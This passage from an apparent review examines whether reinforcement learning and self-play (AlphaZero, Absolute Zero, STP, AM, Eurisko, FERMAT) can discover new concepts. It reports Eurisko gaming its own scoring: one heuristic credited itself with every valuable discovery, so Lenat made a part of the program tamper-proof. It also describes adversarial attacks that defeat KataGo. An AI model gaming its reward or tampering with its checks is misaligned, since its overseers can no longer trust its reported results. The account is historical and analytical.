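Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a small world to measure what training needs in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. Their models learned from games in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so a good player tries the key a couple of times and then switches to the hammer. The researchers controlled how often that switch appeared in the games.

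When the switch appeared in only one of 232 relevant decisions, or less often, none of 90 reinforcement-learning runs learned it. Training made the switch rarer, because the key kept earning rewards. With the switch at one in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four or eight times as much training. The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. When that number was about 35, a run had even odds of learning the switch.

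In successful runs, the model usually learned to switch tools for all nine rules tested, each of which pairs an obstacle with its usual tool. In one run, it learned to switch even for a rule on which it had never tried the other tool during training. This is a simple case of training producing something more general than the successes it rewarded, although the data already contained the general habit of trying the other tool.

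A model that never succeeds needs outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used five models and three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the success rate within 256 tries by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then picked 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, which gave further reinforcement learning some successes to build on. After three rounds, the success rate within 256 tries was 9.8 points above that of the base models.

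These experiments suggest that the supposed boundary is much like the one between axioms and theorems. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small. Bouton's proof is therefore "in" any such model, but only in the sense that it is in the axioms, which doesn't help anyone find it. The practical question is whether the model will produce the proof in a feasible number of tries.

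A model can reach new results just by becoming more reliable. Suppose a result needs five steps in a row, and a model gets each right 1 per cent of the time. It will succeed about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 50 per cent, it will succeed about once in 32 attempts, even though it may not have learned any new steps. This works only if the model sometimes gets the individual steps right and the verifier can reward them. None of the tests measured whether a model can invent a useful concept, so even clear gains in them would not show that a model can close Cao and Yang's vocabulary gap.

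### Self-play without outside problems

A model can also write its own practice problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model acts as both proposer and solver, and the computer checks their work by running programs. There are three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** given a program and an input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
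- **Induction:** given several inputs and outputs, write a program that connects them.

The abduction task is narrower than Peirce's idea of abduction, since the model already has the rule and only has to find a case. The induction task is closer to finding a law. If its inputs were Nim positions and its outputs were "safe" or "unsafe", Bouton's rule would be an excellent answer.

The solver is rewarded for correct answers. The proposer gets no reward if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and otherwise gets more for harder problems. In that case, if the solver succeeds in a fraction $s$ of its tries, the proposer's reward is $1-s$, so two successes in eight give 0.75. This rule keeps producing sets of tries with both successes and failures, the kind that reinforcement learning can use. The system improved on standard tests of both programming and mathematics, although it was trained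 only on programs.

R-Zero, another system from 2025, used two copies of a model, one to set mathematics questions and one to solve them. It had no program to check the answers, so it treated the solver's most common answer as correct. The setter got the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers matched that one. The model also improved, but as the setter learned to write harder questions, the answers used for training became less reliable, because a mistake that the solver made often enough counted as the right answer.

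Three papers from 2026 extend the method. *Dr. Zero* describes a proposer and solver that use a search engine. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for easy questions, so it moves on to questions that take more steps. Searching lets the system learn facts that were not in its model, so it isn't a closed loop. *J-Zero* adds a judge to the proposer and solver, and *G-Zero* applies self-play to open-ended writing.

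"Zero data" in these systems means that people supplied no practice problems for the final stage of training. Absolute Zero still began with a model that had learned programming languages and a great deal of mathematics from human text, and people chose the three kinds of task. Its gains show that a loop can get more out of this knowledge by practising, as the argument about computation implies, but not that it could have built the knowledge from nothing. The proposer's reward measures only difficulty, so a question about adding very long numbers gets the same reward as one that leads to Bouton's rule if the solver succeeds equally often at both.

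## What game-playing systems discovered, and what people learned from them

The optimists' best-known evidence comes from board games. Programs that learned Go and chess by playing themselves beat the world's strongest players and programs and found strategies that experts had missed. A program can win without a theory, but researchers have looked for concepts inside the trained networks and tested what people can learn from them.

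### Move 37

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, used two neural networks. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how they were trained. The first network began by learning to predict human experts' moves, then improved through reinforcement learning. The second learned to predict the winner from games the program played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead, using the first network to pick moves worth considering and the second to help judge the resulting positions.

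On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players usually avoided such moves early in a game because they let the opponent take secure territory along the edge. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at 1 in 10,000. It could make that estimate because it had learned to predict human moves from records of human games. It played the move anyway because its search, which also used what it had learned from self-play, rated the resulting positions highly. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that results can correct human judgment, but not the stricter view that a program should do without human data.

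According to *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), Lee said of the move, "Surely AlphaGo is creative". But a single move is a solution to one position. It could become part of a theory if someone worked out why it was good and when a similar move would work elsewhere. AlphaGo didn't explain this, so players had to look for an explanation themselves.

### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned

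AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It had one neural network, which improved in a loop with a tree search:

1. The network receives a position and gives two outputs. One is $\mathbf{p}$, a list of probabilities for the possible moves. The other is $v$, a prediction of the result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program tries out continuations. It favors moves that have led to good positions so far, moves with a high probability in $\mathbf{p}$, and moves it has seldom tried. The network evaluates each new position, and the program averages these evaluations for every move that led there.
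3. After 1,600 trials, the program counts how often it tried each move. These counts give a second list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually a better guide than $\mathbf{p}$ because the search has looked at what happens next.
4. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result, $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network to bring $\mathbf{p}$ closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ closer to $z$. The improved network then guides the next searches.

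Training tries to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network gives each move the same probability as the search did. In the third, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $c$ is a small constant. This term discourages large parameters, which helps stop the network from fitting accidental features of its training games.

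The loss measures how well the network predicts the search's move choices and the game's result, and it has no term for finding a principle. Suppose a position allows two moves, and the network gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The search tries the first move 400 times and the second 1,200 times, so $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is 0.25 and 0.75. The second term of the loss is then 1.75, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the search. If the network predicted a result of −0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − (−0.2))² = 1.44.

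AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The table combines the results for AlphaGo Zero with those in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

| Program and game | Training time | Self-played games | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
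| AlphaGo Zero with a larger network, Go | 40 days | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on features and rules designed by people. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

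AlphaGo Zero's defeat of AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games, does not by itself show that human data holds a program back, because Master also used features that people had designed and had a smaller network. Silver and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human moves. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Self-play therefore did much better than imitation alone, but the comparison does not show how a program would do if it began with imitation and then played itself for just as long.

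Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from searching during the game. With search, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185. When it played its network's most probable move without searching, it reached 3,055, slightly below the early AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Someone who knows Bouton's rule for Nim can find a winning move without looking ahead. AlphaGo Zero's network had learned which moves were promising, but the program still needed search to play at a superhuman level.

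Each trained program's knowledge was also limited to one game. DeepMind used the same learning method throughout but trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Bouton's idea, by contrast, led to a theory of a whole class of games.

### Openings found and then abandoned

Go players have long studied joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. AlphaGo Zero found several of them during its three days of training. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was also common among professionals. It later switched to a variation previously unknown to people.

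AlphaGo Zero's rediscovery of human sequences suggests that they reflect something about Go and are not just local custom. Its later switch to other sequences shows that self-play can also improve on accepted knowledge. But a joseki is a recommended line of play, and AlphaGo Zero replaced one line with another without giving a general reason that people could apply elsewhere.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go concepts in a different order from people. One of the first things a beginner learns is the ladder, a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones as it zigzags across the board. The chased player escapes only if a friendly stone lies in the way. A beginner who knows this can often tell how a sequence of dozens of moves will end by looking along a diagonal. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders only much later in its training,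 after it had mastered many subtler parts of the game.

### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to test whether a network that had never seen a human game used human concepts. A probe is a simple formula for predicting a concept, such as king safety, from the activity in one layer of the network. The researchers typically fitted each probe on about 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They did this for many concepts, at every layer and at many points in training. For comparison, they also fitted probes to the raw board position and to random numbers.

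Many concepts became predictable from the network's activity after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The activity eventually accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Probes for a threat of checkmate were more accurate in deeper layers, which suggests that the network was computing the opponent's possible moves.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to reproduce the network's evaluations using only the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece. The best weights settled close to the values in chess books, where a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop about 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. This is the best evidence that AlphaZero had part of a theory rather than just a lookup table, because piece values are a few concepts that apply to an enormous number of positions.

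However, a successful probe shows only that information about a concept is present, not that the network uses it. For instance, the network might contain information about something that usually goes along with king safety, rather than king safety itself. The probes also could not find a concept that people lack, because the researchers had to specify each concept in advance.

AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed as it trained, whereas the human range widened over time. In recorded games from before 1800, White almost always opened with the king's pawn, and the variety of first moves was equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely choices. By the end of the twentieth century, it had grown to about 3.7. AlphaZero started with 20 equally likely moves and ended with the equivalent of about seven or eight. Some of its preferences also depended on chance during training. McGrath and colleagues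 compared four training runs on the Ruy Lopez opening, where Black has two main replies of about equal merit. Two runs settled on one reply and two on the other.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero from late in training disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve difficult ideas. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a pattern of network activity that was consistently stronger or weaker along the chosen line, and treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

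Most candidates failed the next two tests:

- **Can another network learn it?** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- **Is it new to people?** They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the candidate better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

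Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages correspond to these scores:

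| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn would attack it, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen straight away. The detour lures the pawn forward and weakens the black king's defenses, though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Luring a pawn forward is a familiar idea in chess, and Schut and colleagues suggest that the planned queen sacrifice was the new element. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

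Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. This is encouraging, but there was no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to expect AlphaZero's general style, which puts less weight on keeping pieces and more on space and activity. When Schut and colleagues taught networks the concept, they addressed this problem by training others on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those improved much less on the concept. A similar comparison with grandmasters would have made the result more convincing.

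The experiment is still the most direct evidence that self-play can produce reusable ideas that people lack. The ideas apply to positions the learner has not seen, and both networks and people seem able to learn them. But nobody stated them as principles. Schut and colleagues taught them with puzzles because people and AlphaZero have no common language for the concepts. People also designed the method that extracted the concepts.

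### How human Go changed

Professional Go is a much larger test of what people learned. After losing to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, the world's top player, said that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program estimated the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have made. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and such moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

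A natural experiment suggests that the programs caused at least some of this trend, though other changes in the game could also have contributed. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Another study in the review found that move quality was fairly stable until a free program of this kind came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with young players gaining the most.

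It is less clear what the players learned. A move counts as novel if nobody played it in earlier recorded games, so a professional who memorises a program's move and is the first to play it adds to the count of novel moves. *Hybrid social learning* reports that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program much more often since 2017. Either copying the program's moves or understanding the reasons for them would produce this increase. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing players on unfamiliar positions, as Schut and colleagues did in chess.

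### Strange tactics that beat superhuman programs

The strongest Go programs also have weaknesses that a human player would not expect. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program to beat KataGo, a leading program that also learns by self-play. The attacker gets KataGo to form a circular chain of stones, then surrounds it. KataGo treats the chain as safe until it can no longer save it. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned the tactic and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs.

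Self-play had not exposed the weakness, probably because a copy of KataGo had the same blind spot and did not know how to exploit it. This is the problem that AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to solve. But adding an opponent that looks for weaknesses has not been enough here. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports what happened after KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training:

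- A retrained attacker won 65 per cent of its games against the version from December 2023, which examined about 4,000 positions per move.
- The developer added positions from this attack too. Another attacker then won 56 per cent of its games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move.

These win rates are lower than the original attack's, so the training helped. But each new attack used a loop with a different shape, which KataGo again misjudged. People handle all these shapes easily because they know that a group of any shape is in danger if it cannot escape or secure a space of its own. KataGo had learned to judge the kinds of groups that came up in its games extremely well, but it had not learned a principle that covered groups of every shape.

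### The trouble with Nim

A similar failure occurs in Nim, a much simpler game. Zhou and Riis's AlphaZero-style program still played poorly in larger positions after they changed its training settings.

One reason is that Bouton's rule depends on parity, whether a number is odd or even. In chess, an extra rook usually helps, so a network can judge a new position by how closely it resembles others. In Nim, every move from a safe position leads to an unsafe one, so resemblance to a safe position is no evidence that a position is safe.

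Small errors also add up. Suppose a network has to decide whether a column of binary digits, one from each pile, contains an odd or even number of ones, and it reads each digit correctly 95 per cent of the time. It gets the right answer about 67 per cent of the time with ten piles and 56 per cent with 20, and does hardly better than chance with 50.

According to Zhou and Riis, parity explains only part of the difficulty, and self-play makes it worse. AlphaZero's loop works when the search improves on the network's first guesses. If the network's evaluations are close to random, the search has nothing reliable to average, and its choices are a poor target for training. Even a little noise can stop the loop from getting started.

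The Nim experiment shows that a method can produce superhuman play in chess and Go and still miss a complete theory that a person can learn in an afternoon. This limit applies to one kind of learner, not to machines in general. A system that searches for short programs, as DreamCoder does, could easily write Bouton's rule if it had the right instructions to build on.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known multi-agent example comes from OpenAI. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, placed two teams in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward when all of them were out of the seekers' sight, and the seekers earned one when they could see a hider. At the start of each game, the seekers had to wait while the hiders prepared. The agents received no reward for using objects, but their strategies went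 through six stages:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. The seekers pushed ramps against the shelters and climbed over the walls.
4. The hiders locked the ramps or took them away before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked all the boxes before the seekers could use them.

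The fifth stage surprised the researchers. In their simulation, an agent could push itself along wherever it stood, even on top of a box it was holding, and the box moved with it. The seekers had found a real regularity that the designers had not intended, though it held only in the simulation.

This autocurriculum stopped once the hiders had locked every box and ramp, because the seekers had nothing else that could get them over a wall. More training could make the agents better at what they already did, but a seventh stage would have needed new objects or rules, which only the researchers could add. The Nim setter's autocurriculum ends in much the same way when the setter faces a player who uses Bouton's rule.

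Baker and colleagues found that agents trained through competition learned more human-like skills than agents rewarded for curiosity. They also tested whether competitive training helped the agents with other tasks, such as remembering where objects were or building something from a plan. It helped with some tasks but not others. The agents had learned to use a ramp to get over a wall, but there is little sign that they had a general concept of a tool.

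### What games supply and science often does not

All of these systems had four advantages that scientists often lack:

| Advantage | In games | In science |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rules | The programmers supply them, and no unknown piece ever appears. | The rules are often what scientists are trying to find. |
| A quick verdict | AlphaZero finished more than 1,300 chess games per second in training. | An experiment can take years and still leave the answer unclear. |
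| A perfect simulator | A program can try 1,600 continuations before a move, and the rules give the exact position after each one. | A simulator contains only the laws that people already know or assume. |
| A fixed goal | Winning means the same thing in every game. | Scientists choose their questions and sometimes change what counts as an answer. |

Some of these advantages matter less than others. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without a simulator of the rules. Instead, it learned from experience to predict the information used in its search. But it still played millions of games with a clear result, and it never had to choose its own goal.

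Mathematics lies between games and the natural sciences. Like a game, it has complete rules and a quick way to check any formal proof, but it does not give a fixed goal to a system that sets its own problems.

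## What happens when a system chooses its own mathematical problems

A proof checker can confirm a proof, but someone has to decide what to prove. Building a theory also takes good definitions. Bouton, for example, had to define a safe combination before he could state his theorem about Nim. Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs that choose their own definitions and questions. The hardest part has been judging interestingness, which is whether a concept or statement is worth pursuing, as distinct from whether it is true.

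### AM

The best-known early attempt is AM, a program Douglas Lenat finished in 1976 for his doctorate at Stanford. In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat writes that AM started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets. About 250 rules of thumb, called heuristics, proposed small tasks and gave reasons for them. For example, a heuristic might propose looking for a generalisation of prime numbers because primes had proved so useful. AM kept the tasks on an agenda and worked first on those with the best reasons. Other heuristics scored the results for usefulness and interest.

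One productive heuristic was to look at the extreme cases of a function. When AM applied it to the number of divisors, numbers with very few divisors led it to the primes. At the other extreme were numbers like 12, which has six divisors, more than any smaller number. Lenat did not know at the time that Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers in 1915.

In one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at unique factorisation, the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. AM found patterns in examples and recorded them as conjectures, but it could not prove anything.

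### How much of AM's success came from Lenat

AM's step from sets to numbers shows why people disputed its achievement. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. One of them tested whether two lists were equal by checking two conditions:

1. The first items are equal.
2. The rest of the lists are equal, by this same test.

Without the first condition, the program no longer compares items. It shortens both lists step by step and checks whether they run out at the same time, so it tests whether they have the same length. AM then replaced every item in a list with one standard symbol, which left a single list for each length. Those lists behave like the natural numbers.

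In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's success partly to its use of Lisp. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short Lisp program often produces a meaningful mathematical concept. Lenat had therefore given AM a set of possible concepts in which good ones were unusually common.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna made a more damaging criticism in 1984. They found that the published descriptions of AM were inconsistent about how the program worked. Special-purpose code did some of the work that the descriptions credited to general heuristics, and Lenat appeared to have written the rule that led AM to numbers specifically for that step. If so, AM's discovery of numbers is weak evidence of what it could have found in a field Lenat did not already know.

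AM also stopped producing good ideas. Lenat and Brown attributed this to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Its rules suited sets and gave less guidance as AM moved further into number theory. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had made superintelligent machines seem close, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

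### Eurisko and the rule that took credit

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as another subject to explore. It needed a new language because AM's heuristics were much longer programs than its concepts, and a small change to a heuristic usually produced nonsense. Eurisko divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as the conditions for using it and the actions to take, so changing one part usually produced another heuristic that made sense.

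Eurisko worked in eight fields, including set theory and the design of fleets for a war game. Its fleets won a national tournament in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat had steered the search by discarding poor results, and gave the program about 40 per cent of the credit for the win.

Eurisko scored its heuristics by the value of the discoveries they contributed to. One heuristic it wrote soon had almost the highest possible score, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could tamper with any safeguard in the ordinary code in the same way, so Lenat put a small part of the program where they could not change it.

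A modern system can avoid part of this problem by using Lean to check its proofs, but it still needs a separate way to judge what is interesting, and it may learn to get high ratings for uninteresting work.

### AlphaProof and its variants of hard problems

AlphaProof mostly avoids having to choose its own problems by starting from human ones. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the method, and a fuller account appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. A language model translated about a million human problems into Lean. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, and each success trained the model that guided its later searches. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

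When AlphaProof could not solve a problem, it generated variations and trained on those until it found a full solution. If a problem concerns every whole number *n*, for instance, a system might first try *n* = 3 or only even values of *n*. The system chooses its own practice problems, but they matter only as steps towards solving the problem that people set.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and its companion AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Other AI systems have since reached gold-medal level.

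### Conjecturer and prover

In mathematical self-play, a conjecturer proposes statements and a prover tries to prove them. Minimo, a system from 2024, did this without learning from human proofs. It started with the axioms of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), arithmetic or group theory, and a language model whose initial settings were random. Minimo used the model to build each conjecture piece by piece, ruling out any choice that would break the grammar of the formal language. The same model then guided the search for a proof.

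Minimo was trained to generate conjectures that were hard but that it could still prove, so the target difficulty rose as it improved. It also learned from failed proof searches. If a search failed to prove one statement but proved another along the way, Minimo could train as if the second had been the goal. In all three fields, it got better at generating true and challenging conjectures.

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, scaled up the idea with a language model that had already learned from human proofs. STP stands for Self-play Theorem Prover. Its conjecturer receives a known theorem, the proof and a lemma (a smaller result that the proof uses), and writes a related statement. The prover makes 32 attempts at it. The conjecturer then trains on statements that pass three tests:

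- **Difficulty.** The prover succeeds in at least one attempt but no more than a quarter of them, which means one to eight successes out of 32.
- **Relevance.** A correct proof uses the lemma.
- **Elegance.** The shortest proof is not too short compared with the statement. STP discards the 20 per cent of remaining conjectures where this ratio is lowest, since a long statement with a short proof is probably just complicated.

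STP also gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the problems it hasn't solved yet, which keeps it from settling on one topic. Over 48 rounds, the Lean version generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. The table compares it with earlier systems. For miniF2F and ProofNet, the earlier system also wrote whole proofs at once and had as many attempts as STP. The other two earlier results came from a system that searched for proofs step by step.

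| Problems | Earlier result | STP |
|---|---|---|
| LeanWorkbook, the main training problems | 13.2% | 28.5% |
| miniF2F, mostly school competition problems | 54.9% | 65.0% |
| ProofNet, university problems | 22.0% | 23.9% |
| PutnamBench, university competition problems | 6 of 644 | 8 of 644 |

STP was allowed 3,200 attempts per problem in the last three results. Its LeanWorkbook score is better than it looks, because many of the statements are false or lack a necessary assumption. Dong and Ma checked a sample and estimated that between 39 and 69 per cent of the statements are provable. STP is no longer a strong prover. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released later in 2025, reached 88.9 per cent on miniF2F.

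The conjectures helped mainly by giving the prover more successes to learn from. In a separate experiment with another proof checker, Isabelle, the prover succeeded in only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining human problems but proved at least 47 per cent of the system's own conjectures.

### Difficult but dull

Dong and Ma printed three conjectures that they had picked to show the system's quality:

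| Known theorem | STP's conjecture |
|---|---|
| $1+x^2 \le (1+x)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 | $1+x^n \le (1+x)^{2n}$ for the same $x$ and every whole number $n \ge 1$ |
| $n-1$ divides $n^k-1$ | Dividing $x^n-1$ by $x-1$ leaves a remainder of at most 1 |
| The sum of one particular infinite series | The same sum with a variable $a$, between 0 and 1, in place of a particular number |

The second conjecture is weaker than the theorem it came from, because the remainder is always 0. The third is a real generalisation, but the formula is centuries old. It also holds for every real number *a*, so there is no need to restrict *a* to values between 0 and 1. These are reasonable exercises for training a prover, but none introduces a concept that could organise other results.

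The reward for difficulty also encourages needless complication. If the prover can reliably add two fractions, the conjecturer can make the task harder by generating a sum of nine fractions with awkward denominators. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) points out that Minimo's conjectures tended to get longer and more complicated without getting deeper. STP needed its elegance test for the same reason, and Onda and colleagues add that STP's conjectures could still cluster around a few topics.

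*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a method that adds a third role, the guide. The conjecturer writes practice problems for a particular unsolved problem, and the guide scores how relevant and clear they are. It marks down messy or overly complex problems, which helps prevent training from collapsing. But the guide is a language model, so its standard for a clean problem presumably comes from human mathematics. The system also works towards a fixed list of theorems.

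### Theorems as a graph

Chen and Li analyse when this kind of self-play can keep expanding the range of theorems a prover can prove. They represent all theorems as points in a network and link two if every prover of the type under study has nearly the same success rate on both. In the simplest version, the conjecturer starts from a theorem the prover has trained on and randomly picks one linked to it. The prover then trains on the new theorem.

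Let $A$ be any finite set of theorems, $\deg(A)$ the total number of links at the theorems in it, and $|\partial A|$ the number of links that lead out of the set. The network is well connected if some fixed number $\kappa$ satisfies

$$\kappa\,|\partial A| \ge \deg(A)$$

for every such set. Chen and Li prove that in this case, given assumptions about how well the prover learns, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

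Suppose each theorem has ten links and κ is 5. If a prover knows 100 theorems, at least 200 of their 1,000 links lead to theorems it doesn't know. Each of those new theorems can account for at most ten of the 200 links, so there are at least 20 new theorems within one step. If the prover learned every theorem within one step each round, the number it knows would grow more than sixfold in ten rounds. But if the theorems formed a single chain, a stretch of 100 would have only two links leading out, and the prover could add only two theorems per round.

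Nobody knows whether real mathematics is well connected in this sense. Theorems that depend on new concepts matter most here, and they may have few links to anything the prover can already do. The number of theorems proved is a poor measure of progress, since a prover could raise it endlessly by proving sums of fractions.

Chen and Li therefore propose a measure of diversity. Start from a theorem drawn at random from the training problems, take $\tau$ random steps through the network, and let $q(x)$ be the probability of ending at theorem $x$. Their measure is

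$$\frac{1}{\sum_x q(x)^2/\pi(x)}$$

where $\pi(x)$ adjusts for the fact that a random walk visits some theorems more often than others. If all these weights are 1 and the walk is equally likely to end at any of 100 theorems, the diversity is 100.

For example, suppose a theorem has ten neighbors. Nine are versions of one calculation, and walks from any of them are equally likely to end at each of the same ten theorems. Walks from the tenth are equally likely to end at each of ten other theorems. A conjecturer that picks every neighbor equally often gets a diversity of about 12. If it picks the tenth half the time, the diversity rises to 20. Chen and Li's proposed improved conjecturer chooses its probabilities this way.

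This measure would discourage a system from writing the same exercise in ever longer forms. But a group of pointless theorems far from the others adds as much diversity as an equally large group that opens a new field. The measure also applies to theorems in a given formal language, and does not reward a system for defining a concept that makes many of them easier to prove.

### An evolved measure of interest

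Self-play provers like Minimo and STP state new theorems but don't add new definitions. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program can also create concepts. It has nine rules for making definitions, four for making conjectures, and actions for proving or disproving a conjecture with an automatic prover. One rule turns "*x* times *z* equals *y*" into "there is some *z* for which *x* times *z* equals *y*", which means that *x* divides *y*. Another can count how many numbers divide *y*, and requiring that count to be exactly two gives the primes.

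The rules can produce far too many concepts to explore, so the program needs a score for each one. Lenat wrote AM's scoring rules by hand, but Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved theirs:

1. A language model writes several short programs that score concepts.
2. Each program guides explorations in FERMAT that last up to 60 seconds.
3. The researchers' software counts how many items the explorations reach from a list of known mathematics. For number theory, the list contains 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a textbook.
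4. The language model writes new scoring programs based on the most successful ones.

In one version, called EvoAbstract, the language model also looks for useful pieces of the best programs every eight rounds and stores them for reuse. The table shows the average number of listed items reached from three starting points. The last column is for a number system with 27 elements, whose list had 67 items.

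| How the program scored concepts | Zero and adding one | Basic arithmetic | 27-element system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Preferring concepts that take few steps to build | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Evolved program | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved program with reusable pieces | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

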